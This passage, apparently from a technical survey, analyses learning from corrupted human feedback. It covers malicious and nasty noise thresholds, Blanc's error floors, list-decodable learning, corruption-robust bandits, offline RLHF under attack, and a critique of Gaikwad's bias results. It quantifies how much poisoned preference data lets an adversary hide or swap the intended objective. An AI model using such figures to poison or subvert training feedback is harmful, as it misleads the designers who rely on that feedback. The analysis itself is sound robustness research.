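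The original running example needed a corruption rate of 10% because world B had no corruption, so errors in world A had to remove the whole difference between the two honest records. When both worlds can have corruption, each needs only half as much. Insertion alone could not have produced the original example at any rate below 100%, because some honest judgments for the hedged answer would have remained in world A's record, and an uncorrupted world B never produces such judgments.

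These figures also assume consistent overseers. When honest overseers are less consistent, an adversary can succeed by inserting a smaller fraction of the judgments. For the earlier pair who picked the hedged answer on 60% and 40% of disputed prompts, the TV on those prompts is 0.2, so the saboteur who wrote one sixth of the disputed judgments was exactly at the threshold of 0.2/1.2. Over the whole record the TV is 0.02, so it is enough for inserted judgments to make up about 2% of the record.

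### Kearns and Li's threshold

Learning theorists usually fix the required accuracy first, then ask how much corruption a learner can tolerate. They work in the *probably approximately correct* (PAC) framework, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that a successful learner must, with high probability, return a rule with an error below the target. It must do this for any true rule in a known class and any distribution of inputs. The guarantee covers every distribution because people may know little about the conditions in which the learner will be used.

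That requirement also makes impossibility proofs easier, because the prover can choose the distribution. The method of induced distributions uses this freedom, as in the earlier example of an adversary who submits a rare, disputed input with the wrong label. Kearns and Li's theorem turns that example into an exact threshold for *malicious noise*, in which the adversary controls a random selection of entries and may write anything in them. The theorem applies to any class containing two rules that agree on some input u and disagree on some input v.

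Let v make up a fraction τ of the inputs and u the rest. The learner then receives

- u with its label, with probability (1 − η)(1 − τ);
- v with the right label, with probability (1 − η)τ;
- v with the wrong label, with probability η.

The last two are equal when η = τ/(1 + τ), and at that rate both rules induce the same data. Since any rule that gets v wrong has an error of at least τ, a learner that succeeds 95% of the time in one world fails at least 95% of the time in the other. At higher rates, an adversary can fill its surplus entries with honest ones, so no learner tolerates those rates either. This threshold is the same as the condition for inserted feedback with a total variation distance of τ.

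A learner with target error τ can tolerate a malicious noise rate of at most τ/(1 + τ), which is almost the same as τ when τ is small. For a target of 1% error, the limit is 0.99% malicious noise, compared with almost 50% random flips. Equivalently, malicious noise at rate η gives an error floor of η/(1 − η).

Whether 1% malicious noise hides the right objective depends on how often the candidate objectives disagree. In the running example, it would leave about ten honest judgments on disputed prompts for every inserted one, so a majority vote would identify the right objective. But the same 1% could hide the difference between two objectives that disagree on only 1% of prompts. The corrupted fraction determines how often two objectives must disagree for the feedback to distinguish them, and a rich enough class of objectives always contains some pair that disagrees less often than that.

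If the adversary can choose which labels to flip, about half as much corruption is enough to defeat the most common kind of learner, which picks the rule that best fits the data. Diochnos gives an example with strings of bits and rules that depend only on how many ones a string contains. The adversary selects enough of these counts to cover a fraction τ of the inputs, then flips just over half of the labels at each selected count. The best-fitting rule is wrong on all of those inputs, so flipping slightly more than τ/2 of the labels causes an error of at least τ. In the running example, flipping 5% of the judgments creates a tie between the right and wrong objectives. Flipping slightly more gives the wrong objective a majority, and more data then makes the learner more likely to choose it.

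### Learners that may toss a coin

Some sources give the threshold for malicious noise as 2τ/(1 + 2τ), which for small τ is almost twice Kearns and Li's threshold. The higher figure applies to learners that may randomise, whereas Kearns and Li assume that the learner returns a deterministic rule, which always gives the same answer to the same input. A randomising learner can toss a coin whenever the input is v, so it errs on v half the time in each world and has an overall error of τ/2. To force that error up to τ, the adversary needs a disputed input that makes up 2τ of the data, and replacing τ with 2τ in the earlier formula gives 2τ/(1 + 2τ). For a target error of 10%, the thresholds are 9.1% for deterministic rules and 16.7% for randomised ones.

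Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved in 1999 that under malicious noise at rate η, no randomised learner can guarantee an error below half the deterministic floor of η/(1 − η). Their learner reached this limit only with more data than there are possible inputs. With realistic amounts of data, its error fell only to six sevenths of the deterministic floor. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, closed this gap and found the exact floors for two other standard kinds of corruption.

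Under *nasty noise*, the adversary sees the entire clean record and then picks which entries to replace, up to a fraction of about η. Under *agnostic noise*, the adversary can change only labels. It commits in advance to a labelling, possibly randomised, that differs from the true rule on at most a fraction η of inputs, and the learner receives all its labels from that labelling.

| Kind of corruption | Floor for deterministic rules | At η = 0.1 | Floor for randomised rules | At η = 0.1 |
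|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) | 11.1% | ½·η/(1 − η) | 5.6% |
| Nasty, input distribution unknown | 2η | 20% | 3η/2 | 15% |
| Nasty, input distribution known | 2η | 20% | η | 10% |
| Agnostic | 2η | 20% | η | 10% |

All of these are worst cases that remain even with unlimited data. Blanc's learners come within any chosen margin of the randomised floors. For malicious and nasty noise, the number of examples they need grows with the inverse square of that margin.

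### The half-and-half mixture

The deterministic floor of 2η comes from a construction by Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz in which two rules disagree on a fraction 2η of inputs. Whichever rule is true, the adversary replaces the labels on those inputs with fair coin tosses. Half of the tosses match the true label, so only a fraction η of all labels change. The learner therefore receives the same half-and-half mixture of the two rules' labels in either case.

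The construction then puts all of the disagreement on one *heavy* input, which makes up 2η of the data. A deterministic rule must give one answer for this input, and in one of the two worlds that answer is always wrong, for an error of 2η. A rule that answers by tossing a fair coin has an error of η in both worlds.

The difference requires a heavy input. Suppose the disputed 10% of the running example consists of one question that users ask repeatedly, and the adversary flips 5% of all judgments. A deterministic policy then has a loss of zero in one world and 10% in the other. If the disputed 10% instead consists of a thousand different prompts, the designer can toss a coin for each one in advance and store the results. The stored policy is deterministic, but it gets roughly half the disputed prompts right in either world, so its loss is close to 5% in both. Blanc proves that this rounding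 works whenever no input is heavy.

Blanc considers the deterministic bound unsatisfactory for this reason, and remarks that in practice a learner may as well memorise the labels of heavy inputs. Memorising helps only if someone knows the right label, since the record contains both labels equally often. But a person can look into one frequent question more easily than a thousand rare ones.

Choosing at random between the two candidate objectives on each disputed prompt limits the damage from not knowing which one is intended, but it doesn't help the learner find out. This may be a poor tradeoff for some purposes. A policy that gives the better answer to half of the disputed prompts follows neither objective, and an overseer who held either one would find it erratic.

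### How a learner reaches the malicious floor

A learner facing malicious noise isn't told which entries are honest. Blanc's learner looks for a randomised rule that does well on every subset of the record that could be the honest part, meaning every subset of the right size that some candidate rule fits perfectly.

For example, if accuracy and confidence are the only candidates, the record of 1,100 entries has two possible honest parts of 1,000 entries each. Both contain the 900 undisputed entries, but one adds the 100 judgments for the hedged answer and the other adds the 100 judgments for the confident answer. A rule that tosses a coin on disputed prompts gets about 50 entries wrong in either part, an error of 5%. The table's formula, half of η/(1 − η), also gives 5% when η is one eleventh.

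Blanc proves that a suitable rule exists for any class of candidates and gives an algorithm for finding it. The algorithm repeatedly finds the candidate on which the current rule does worst and adjusts the rule towards it, producing a random mixture of majority votes among up to seven candidates. Blanc also gives a counterexample where a random mixture of single candidates is not enough. So a designer may be unable to get the policy with the best guarantee by drawing one candidate objective at random and following it.

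A designer also has to know what kind of corruption to expect. For deterministic rules, fitting the data as well as possible is optimal under malicious, nasty and agnostic noise. But Blanc proves that no single randomised algorithm achieves the lowest possible error under both malicious and agnostic noise. The learner built for malicious noise still has lower error than the best deterministic rules under all three kinds of noise, and its error under agnostic noise is at most 3η/2.

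The labelling that the adversary commits to differs from the true rule on at most a fraction η of inputs, so a learner that imitated it perfectly, including its coin tosses, would have an error of at most η, which is the agnostic floor. In the worst case, therefore, no amount of data lets a learner do better than faithfully imitating the corrupted overseer.

Blanc also points out that researchers measure error under agnostic noise in two ways, against the true rule or against the corrupted labels. By the second measure, fitting the data is enough to achieve the optimal error of about η. Testing a reward model on held-out judgments from the same overseers uses this second measure, so it can understate the model's true error. In the running example with 5% of judgments flipped, a model that always prefers the confident answer disagrees with 5% of the held-out judgments, but its true error is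 10% if the overseer wanted accuracy.

### Why nasty noise is worse

Nasty noise has a higher floor when the learner doesn't know the input distribution, because the adversary can then hide how much an input matters. Blanc's lower bound uses a large number of inputs. With η = 0.1 and 1,003 inputs, the true distribution and the corrupted record look like this:

| Input | Share of true inputs | Share of the record | Labels in the record |
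|---|---|---|---|
| One "coin" input | 9.9% | 19.8% | both, equally often |
| One "hidden" input | 10% | 0.08% | always wrong |
| Each of the 1,001 others | 0.08% | 0.08% | always right |

The adversary has removed almost every entry about the hidden input, leaving just enough wrong ones to make it look like the other rare inputs. It fills the freed space with false labels on the coin input. The learner sees 1,002 rare inputs with consistent labels and knows that one of those labels is wrong, but it can't tell which, so its best response is to accept them all. Accepting the wrong label adds 10% to its error, and the coin input adds another 5% because any guess there is wrong half the time. The total error is 15%, or 3η/2.

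Whatever the adversary does, Blanc's learner is wrong on at most 3η/2 of the clean record. Its errors on the entries the adversary leaves alone make up at most η/2 of the record, and the replaced entries add at most η, even if the learner gets all of them wrong.

When the input distribution is unknown, a nasty adversary who controls a third of the record can raise the lowest achievable error to 50%, the same as blind guessing, even if the learner has unlimited data. This lowers the corrupted fraction that makes the objective unrecoverable from one half to one third.

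A learner that knows the input distribution would notice that an input which should make up a tenth of the record has almost vanished, which is why the floor falls from 3η/2 to η. A clean sample of unlabeled inputs is enough to replace full knowledge of the distribution. For preference feedback, that sample would be a trustworthy log of the prompts users send, without any judgments. At η = 0.1, the log reduces the worst-case error from 15% to 10%.

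The floors don't take computation time into account. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare the two kinds of noise for efficient algorithms, which run in a reasonable time. When the input distribution is unknown, they can convert any efficient learner with error e under malicious noise into one with error of about e(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. Inserting the two malicious floors for e gives 2η and 3η/2, so for efficient algorithms, moving from malicious to nasty noise adds no more error than the table already implies.

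The comparison is very different when the input distribution is known. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Blanc and colleagues construct, for any factor r, a learning problem that an efficient algorithm can solve at some rate of malicious noise, but on which no efficient algorithm gets even 51% of answers right when the noise is nasty and its rate is r times lower. Their malicious-noise learner relies on contradictions. If an input appears with both labels, the adversary must have written at least one of them, which gives the learner some information about where the adversary acted. A nasty adversary can avoid creating a contradiction by overwriting the honest entry. The problems are artificial and built from cryptographic functions, so they show that a large gap is possible but give no reason to expect one for ordinary preference data.

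### When most of the feedback is corrupted

When more than half of the feedback is corrupted, the adversary can support several false objectives at once. Suppose overseers choose their favourite from a long list of answers to each prompt, and only a quarter of the choices are genuine. The genuine overseers favour accuracy, and the adversary supplies three more groups of the same size that consistently favour confidence, brevity and politeness respectively. Each objective then accounts for a quarter of the record. The record would be the same if the genuine overseers favoured any of the other three objectives and the adversary supplied the remaining groups. A learner that must name one objective will therefore be right at most a quarter of the time for at least one of the four possible true objectives.

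A learner that cannot identify the true objective can still return a short list of candidates, with a guarantee that at least one is close to the truth. This is called *list-decodable learning*. If a fraction η of the feedback is corrupted and different objectives never lead to the same choice, each candidate must match its own separate share of the feedback, at least as large as the genuine share 1 − η. There can therefore be at most 1/(1 − η) candidates, which is two when half of the feedback is corrupted, four at 75%, and ten at 90%. Choosing among the candidates requires verified data from outside this feedback.

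The figure depends on the objectives leading to different choices. A quarter of the record also supports an objective that favours accuracy on half of the prompts and brevity on the rest, because it shares that support with the accuracy and brevity objectives. The list of four covers this mixed objective only roughly, since the closest objectives on it match it on half of the prompts.

The problem is worse with pairwise comparisons, because each prompt allows only two judgments and an adversary who writes half of the entries can make both equally common on every prompt. Every possible pattern of preferences then fits the record, and a short list of candidates is useful only if the designer already had a short list of plausible objectives. The guarantee of about 1/(1 − η) candidates therefore requires both rich feedback and some limit on which objectives are possible.

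In *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) study a setting that provides both. The genuine observations are points in a high-dimensional space, drawn from a bell curve around an unknown centre with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. They make up a share α = 1 − η of the data, and the remaining points can be anything, even points chosen after looking at the genuine ones. The learner has to find the centre. With unlimited data, a candidate centre fits if every region of the space contains at least α times as many points as a bell curve around that centre would put there.

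An argument that Chen and colleagues take from earlier work shows why the list can be short when the candidates are far apart.

1. Suppose 4/α candidates fit, and all are at least 10·√(ln(1/α)) apart. Divide the space into regions, so that every point belongs to its nearest candidate.
2. Because the candidates are so far apart, each candidate's bell curve has at least half of its probability in its own region.
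3. The record must contain at least α times that amount there, so each region holds at least α/2 of all the data.
4. Together, the 4/α regions would hold at least twice as much data as there is, which is impossible.

There are thus fewer than 4/α such candidates, which matches 1/(1 − η) up to a constant factor. However, even the best entry on a list of about this length can miss the true centre by a distance of order √(ln(1/α)), and earlier work showed that no list whose length is only a power of 1/α can avoid this. When α is small, the bell curve around the best entry may barely overlap with the genuine data.

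Chen and colleagues asked how long the list must be if its best entry has to lie within a small distance ε of the truth. They found that the necessary and sufficient length is

exp(c·ln²(1/α)/ε²),

where the constant c differs between the upper and the lower bound. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, and before this result nobody knew whether any list of a length independent of the dimension would do.

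The proof again counts how much of the data each region must hold. When L candidates lie close together, each bell curve has most of its probability in other candidates' regions, so step 2 fails. But a geometric property of bell curves guarantees that each curve still places more than an even share of its probability in its own candidate's region. In the simplest case, where the candidates surround a common centre evenly, this share is at least (1/L)·exp(bε·√(ln L)) for some constant b. Multiplying the share by α and adding over all L regions gives α·exp(bε·√(ln L)), which cannot exceed 1. Solving for L gives a bound of the stated form.

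Because of the ε² in the exponent, halving the permitted error multiplies the exponent by four. This raises the length of the list to roughly its fourth power, so a list of ten becomes a list of ten thousand. Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces such a list. For a fixed α and ε, its running time is polynomial in the number of dimensions, but the number of observations it requires grows exponentially with the length of the list.

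## What corruption costs when learning is online

When a fixed share of the feedback is corrupted, the amount of corruption grows with the data, so more data can't reduce the learner's error below a certain level. A learner that keeps interacting with its overseer may face corruption that eventually stops growing, for example if a saboteur runs out of fake accounts or the overseer learns to see past a confident tone. The learner can then wait until honest feedback outweighs corrupted feedback. Online learning theory measures how much the learner loses before that happens.

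### Rounds, regret and the budget

In each of T rounds, the learner picks an action, such as an answer to a prompt, and the overseer's honest feedback follows the intended objective. An adversary may change the feedback before the learner receives it. This is a *bandit problem* because the learner gets feedback only on the actions it picks. As before, its regret is its shortfall in true reward against the best policy. If regret is *sublinear*, meaning it grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, whereas with linear regret the learner keeps losing a constant amount per round.

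The budget C limits the total corruption, which is commonly measured in one of two ways. Work that follows *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) adds up the sizes of the changes, while other work counts the corrupted rounds. If ten thousand rounds are each changed by 0.01, the total is 100 by the first measure and 10,000 by the second. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) points out that the two measures are equal when the adversary can only flip preference labels, because every flip has size 1.

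In an older theory, an adversary sets the rewards, and the algorithms achieve regret of order √T whatever the adversary does. These algorithms treat the adversary's rewards as the real ones, so they don't solve the problem of corrupted feedback. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) gives this as one reason why corruption can't be treated as a change in the rewards. The other reason is that an adversary who has seen the learner's action can break the assumed relation between actions and rewards.

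How fast regret grows with C also depends on whether it is measured in corrupted or true rewards. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) compares its own bound with an earlier one that grows only with √C, and explains that the earlier bound measures regret in corrupted rewards. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) proves a lower bound for such √C terms. If the best action beats the others by at least Δ, then for large enough C and T there are two worlds such that every policy has regret of at least (1/16)·min(√T, √(C/Δ)) in at least one of them. The adversary in that proof never makes a worse action look best. When regret is measured in true rewards, the regret due to corruption is proportional to C.

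### The basic lower bound

Suppose there are two actions, X and Y, and no noise. In world A, X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0. In world B, the values are swapped.

1. In world B the adversary does nothing. In world A it reverses the feedback for the first C rounds, reporting 0 for X and 1 for Y. Each change has size 1, so this uses exactly the budget by either measure.
2. During those rounds the learner receives the same feedback in both worlds, so it picks X equally often in both.
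3. Whatever it picks is wrong in exactly one of the worlds and costs 1 there. Over C rounds the two regrets therefore add up to C, and at least one of them is C/2 or more.

With T = 10,000 and C = 1,000, every learner has a regret of at least 500 in one of the worlds. If the budget limits the total size of the changes and the adversary can act in both worlds, the adversary can force more regret by always reporting ½. Each change then has size ½, so the deception can last 2C rounds (if T ≥ 2C) and the bound rises to C.

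If C is a fixed share η of T, the proof gives an average loss of at least η/2 per round, however long the interaction lasts. So a learner can have sublinear regret only if total corruption grows more slowly than T. When the number of actions is finite, this condition is also sufficient, since the algorithm in *Versatile Dueling Bandits* achieves sublinear regret whenever it holds.

In the running example, suppose the overseer values accuracy but continues to be swayed by a confident tone, misjudging a tenth of the prompts in every period. Then C is T/10, and the regret bounds for small budgets do not help.

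### An adversary who sees the action first

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) left a gap between a lower bound on regret of order C, the total corruption, and an upper bound of order KC for K actions. Whether the number of actions matters depends partly on when the adversary moves, because an adversary who moves after the learner can avoid using its corruption budget on rounds where the feedback would be uninformative.

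Suppose one of d actions has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. The adversary reports 0 the first C times the learner picks the good action, so the learner sees only zeros until it picks that action for the (C + 1)th time.

In the first dC/2 rounds, the learner can pick fewer than half of the d actions more than C times each. If the good action is chosen at random, then with probability at least one half the adversary's budget lasts through those rounds. In that case, the learner has picked the good action at most C times and lost at least dC/2 − C, so its expected regret is at least dC/4 − C/2. With ten actions and C = 100, this bound is 200, compared with 50 from the two-action proof.

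In a *linear bandit*, the true reward of an action is a weighted sum of d known features, with unknown weights. The d actions above are the special case where each action has its own feature. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) combines two earlier lower bounds to show that regret must be at least of order d√T + dC. The first term comes from ordinary noise and remains even if C is zero. When given C, the paper's algorithm matches the bound up to logarithmic factors, so neither term can be improved by much.

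The same rate holds for comparisons. In a *dueling bandit*, the learner submits two answers per round and sees only which one the overseer prefers. A *link function* turns the difference between the answers' true rewards into the probability of preferring the first. In Di and colleagues' version, the adversary sees both answers and the honest preference, then decides whether to flip it. Regret counts the shortfall of both answers. Their algorithm has regret of order (d√T + dC)/κ, up to logarithms, which they prove is nearly optimal.

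The number κ is the smallest slope of the link function, meaning the minimum rate at which the preference probability changes with reward. For the usual logistic link, the slope is 0.25 when two answers are equally good but only about 0.018 when one is better by 4 units. At that gap, the overseer prefers the better answer about 98% of the time. Making that answer slightly worse would barely change this rate, so the comparison provides little evidence about its exact value. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) derives a lower bound in which both d√T and dC are divided by κ, plus a term for judgments that arrive late. For the logistic link, Di and colleagues remove κ from the √T term of their upper bound, but κ remains in the corruption term.

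### An overseer who improves with practice

An adversary who flips preferences at will is a pessimistic model of an ordinary person. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) cites behavioural studies in which people's judgments improve as they interact with a system. In the paper's model, the overseer misperceives how much better one answer is than the other. The error in round t can be arbitrary, even adversarial, but its size is at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), where ρ is between 0 and 1. A smaller ρ means the overseer improves faster.

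Over T rounds these caps add up to about T^ρ. With the constant set to 1 and T = 10,000:

| ρ | Largest error in round 100 | Largest error in round 10,000 | T^ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 1,585 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |

Cheng and colleagues prove that every learner, even one that knows ρ, can face regret of order d·max(√T, T^ρ), where d is the number of features. At ρ = 0.5 the two terms are equal, so the overseer's errors increase the regret from ordinary noise by at most a constant factor. At ρ = 0.8 the errors dominate, and at ρ = 1 regret grows linearly with T.

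The proof starts with an apparently easier problem in which the learner receives noisy numerical rewards instead of comparisons. The main idea can be shown with one feature, the tone a of an answer, which ranges from −β for hedged to β for confident. The overseer's ideal tone θ is β in one world and −β in the other, and an answer's true reward is θa − a²/2, which is highest when a = θ.

1. The adversary adds −θa to the reward, which cancels the only part that depends on θ. In both worlds the learner now observes −a²/2 plus noise.
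2. This change is never larger than β². Set β² to T^(ρ−1), the cap in the final round. Earlier caps are at least as large, so the same corruption is allowed in every round.
3. An answer falls short of the ideal by (a − θ)²/2. The shortfalls in the two worlds add up to a² + β², which is at least β². After T rounds, the regret in one world is therefore at least β²T/2, or T^ρ/2.

With ρ = 0.8 and T = 10,000, the regret is at least 792. For d features, Cheng and colleagues give each feature's weight a random sign and state a lower bound on regret of d·T^ρ/4.

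The argument extends from rewards to comparisons by splitting a learner that submits two answers per round into two learners, one that uses only the first answers and one that uses only the second. If every learner with direct rewards must have regret of at least R, the argument goes, the pair must have at least 2R. A linear link function then turns differences in reward into preference probabilities and changes regret only by a constant factor. With one feature, the adversary can also cancel the effect of θ directly by adding −θ(a − a′) to the perceived difference between answers a and a′, so that the preference probabilities no longer depend on θ. This change can be twice as large as before, so β² has to be half as large, but regret is still of order T^ρ.

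The proof shows that gradual improvement doesn't help the learner in the worst case, even though late judgments are almost honest. Abrupt flips hide a large difference between two objectives for about T^ρ rounds, while fading errors hide a small difference, of about T^(ρ−1), in all T rounds. For T = 10,000 and ρ = 0.8, this means changes of size 1 in 1,585 rounds or changes of size 0.16 in all 10,000. The total change is the same, and so is the order of the regret. With fading errors, the late judgments are accurate enough to separate very different objectives, but the two that remain differ by less than the overseer's remaining error.

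This result concerns the objectives that are hardest to separate. If accuracy and confidence differ by a fixed amount on disputed prompts, and the overseer's errors eventually become much smaller than that difference, the learner can tell from the late judgments which one is intended.

Cheng and colleagues write only that their result "hints" that gradual corruption is no easier. The earlier bounds for abrupt flips apply to finitely many actions or linear rewards, whereas theirs applies to a continuous range of actions and rewards with a single peak. They leave open whether, for single-peaked rewards, arbitrary corruption with the same total might be worse. Their algorithm, which is given ρ, matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

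The dependence on T is also better supported than the factor d. Their proof cancels one feature's contribution at a time. To hide the signs of all the weights at once, the adversary would have to cancel every contribution in the same round, which takes a larger change than the cap allows unless the weights are smaller. He and colleagues also cite algorithms for linear rewards in which errors of at most ε in every round add regret of order √d·εT. The regret from evenly spread corruption may therefore grow with √d, not d.

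### When the learner doesn't know the budget

The rates given so far for the algorithms of He and colleagues, Di and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues assume that the learner knows C or ρ. It's hard to see how a learner would get that number, and not knowing it can make the learner perform much worse against an adversary who sees its actions.

Action X is worth ½ in both worlds, while action Y is worth 0 in world A and 1 in world B. If a learner's expected regret in world A, which has no corruption, is at most R, it picks Y at most 2R times on average, because each pick loses ½. In world B, the adversary leaves X alone but reports 0 whenever the learner picks Y, which uses 1 unit of its budget each time. While the budget lasts, the learner behaves as it would in world A. A budget of 4R lasts all T rounds with probability at least one half. In that case the learner picks X at least T −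 4R times and loses ½ each time, so its expected regret in world B is at least (T − 4R)/4.

For T = 10,000 and R = 100, a corruption budget of C = 400 forces a regret of at least 2,400. If the learner had known C, it could have picked Y 401 times and determined which world it was in, with a regret of about 200 in world A.

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* exploits the same weakness in learners whose regret without corruption grows only with log T. Such a learner can pick the worse of two actions at most about log(T)/Δ² times, where Δ is the gap between them. With a gap of 0.2 and T = 10,000, it stops trying the action that looks worse after roughly 230 tries, so early corruption can turn it away from the better action for a long time. *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* (2023) proves a similar result for a seller who sets prices, where a corruption budget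 of 2R can force linear regret.

For linear bandits, He and colleagues prove that a corruption budget C of order R/d is enough to cause linear regret in a learner whose clean regret is R. The best possible clean regret is of order d√T, so a learner that achieves it can suffer linear regret once C reaches order √T. A learner given C in advance can still keep its regret to order d√T at that budget.

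A learner can instead guess a budget C̄ and prepare for it. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) notes that an overestimate keeps the guarantee valid but can increase the regret bound. Under He and colleagues' rate, a learner that prepares for 1,000 when the true budget is 10 has a bound about ten times higher than necessary at T = 10,000. If it guesses too low, it may have no useful guarantee. He and colleagues show that this tradeoff is the best possible up to logarithmic factors, so a learner can tolerate more corruption only by accepting more regret when the feedback is uncorrupted.

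The attack needs little corruption because the adversary changes rewards only when the learner picks Y. An adversary who must act before the learner chooses has to change Y's reward in nearly every round, since it doesn't know when the learner will try Y. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) describes a general method for this case, with a budget that counts the largest change to any action's reward in each round. With this method, the learner doesn't need to know the budget, and the regret bound is multiplied only by a factor of order log T.

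*Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) shows that a seller who doesn't know C can still guarantee less than one who does, even when the adversary fixes its attacks in advance, if the guarantee must hold with probability at least 1 − 1/T. The proof compares an honest buyer who values a product at ½ with a corrupted one who values it at 1. During some stretch of rounds, the seller rarely tries a price above ½, and the adversary hides the buyer's higher value in those rounds.

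Rewards with a single peak are harder to attack. One of Cheng and colleagues' algorithms for such rewards has a clean regret of order √T, up to logarithms, and keeps regret sublinear when total corruption is unknown but below the order of T^(3/4). This is probably because the learner can't stop gathering evidence as it did with Y. If the true peak is elsewhere, the rewards slope upwards even around the answer the learner believes is best, so the adversary has to keep corrupting feedback to hide the slope. The tradeoff remains, since tuning this algorithm to withstand more corruption raises its regret on honest feedback.

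### Preference data collected in advance

Much preference training uses a fixed dataset, so the learner can't keep testing an option until a saboteur's corruption budget runs out. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2025) studies a dataset of compared behaviours in which a fraction η of the pairs is corrupted, either by flipped preferences or by altered descriptions of the behaviour. With m comparisons, the corruption budget is C = ηm, which grows with the dataset.

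Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, extend the problem to several agents, each with its own preferences. The attacker sees the whole dataset before choosing which entries to alter. They measure success by the *Nash gap*, the total that the agents could still gain if each changed only its own policy. For n agents and data that cover every feature, their method guarantees a gap of order

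n·η^(1−o(1)) + n/√m,

where the exponent 1 − o(1) means that the first term is slightly larger than nη. More data shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. They describe the nearly linear dependence on η as optimal, in line with the error floors for a fixed corrupted fraction.

If the data cover only an equilibrium and the cases where one agent departs from it, the guarantee weakens to order n√η, with the same dependence on η as in the single-agent results. Ignoring constants, 1% corruption adds 0.1 per agent to the bound instead of 0.01. This is an upper bound, so the larger gap may be avoidable.

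Coverage matters because an attacker can concentrate on whatever the data rarely cover, such as the disputed prompts in the running example. Nika and colleagues' bound for full coverage therefore grows as the least-covered feature becomes rarer. For preferences, the *difference* between the two compared behaviours has to vary. Even a million honest comparisons between equally confident answers contain no direct evidence about how much the overseer values confidence.

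## Systematic errors on part of the inputs: weak evidence or exact imitation

An overseer's errors may all fall on one kind of prompt. Gaikwad studies this case in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper from September 2025, and compares the overseer to a compass that points the wrong way in certain regions. Gaikwad claims in the abstract that a learner needs exponentially many samples to find the intended objective from such feedback, unless an oracle identifies where the feedback is unreliable. The proofs don't support this claim, because they cover feedback that is only weak, not feedback that misleads the learner as the comparison suggests. More data helps only when the feedback is weak.

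### The lower bound

Suppose the feedback is biased on a share α of the prompts, with strength ε. Two candidate objectives agree on all other prompts, and a learner that follows the wrong one loses γ in value. Prompts arrive at random, and the learner decides for each one whether to ask for a judgment.

1. On a biased prompt, the overseer picks a given answer with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. These are the bent coins from earlier, so each judgment has a KL divergence of κ = 4ε·atanh(2ε).
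2. On all other prompts, the judgments have the same distribution in both worlds and add nothing.
3. On average, at most αn of n prompts are biased, and the learner can't change that by choosing its questions cleverly. KL adds up over the record, so the total is at most nακ.
4. The exponential form of the two-point bound then gives an expected loss, in the worse world, of at least (γ/4)·exp(−nακ).

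With α = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000, κ is about 0.081 and the bound is about 0.004γ.

The bound shrinks exponentially as n grows, so it allows a loss as small as γ/100 after only about 800 prompts. The abstract instead gives the number of samples needed as exp(nαε²), which can't be right as written because n is the number of samples.

### The flagging oracle

For the upper bound, Gaikwad gives the learner an oracle that flags every biased prompt. The learner collects T judgments on flagged prompts and takes a majority vote, which picks the wrong world with probability at most exp(−2Tε²). The learner must go through about 1/α prompts to find each flagged one, so the total number of prompts needed is

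(1/(2αε²))·ln(γ/target gap),

where the target gap is the expected loss the designer will accept. With the same α and ε, a target of γ/100 takes about 230 flagged prompts, or about 4,600 prompts altogether. Gaikwad counts all of these as queries, although the overseer has to judge only the 230. A test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough does better, with about 60 flagged judgments and 1,200 prompts on average.

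That is already close to the 800 in the lower bound, which applies to learners without an oracle. So the oracle doesn't overcome an exponential barrier. A learner given both candidate objectives can compute where they disagree, so it doesn't need the oracle. A learner that isn't given them might need help finding the biased prompts, but the two-world proof doesn't show how much harder its task is.

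Gaikwad also considers imperfect flaggers. A flagger that misses half of the biased prompts doubles the number of prompts required, and false alarms increase that number further. If 5% of prompts are biased, and a flagger catches 80% of them but also marks 10% of the unbiased prompts, about 70% of the prompts it marks are false alarms.

### When both worlds produce the same labels

The lower bound gets smaller as ε grows, which is odd because ε is called bias strength, and a stronger bias should make learning harder. In the upper-bound proof, however, a larger ε means the overseer is right more often. It picks the better answer on 60% of the biased prompts at ε = 0.1 and on 90% at ε = 0.4.

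Gaikwad's definitions reverse both the better answer on the biased prompts and the direction of the bias between the two worlds. If the direction means towards or away from the better answer, the two reversals cancel. Suppose the overseer in world A of the running example values accuracy, but the bias pulls them away from the better answer, so they pick the confident answer on 60% of disputed prompts. In world B, the overseer values confidence and the bias pulls them towards the better answer, so they also pick the confident answer on 60%. The labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so the KL is zero, not κ. The two-point bound then gives a loss of at least γ/2, whatever n is.

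The table shows how often each overseer picks the hedged answer on disputed prompts, depending on how the labels lean.

| How the labels lean | World A (values accuracy) | World B (values confidence) | KL per disputed judgment | Objective favoured by a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the better answer in both worlds | 60% | 40% | 0.081 | The intended one |
| Away from the better answer in both worlds | 40% | 60% | 0.081 | The wrong one |
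| Away in A, towards in B | 40% | 40% | 0 | Confidence, whatever the overseer values |

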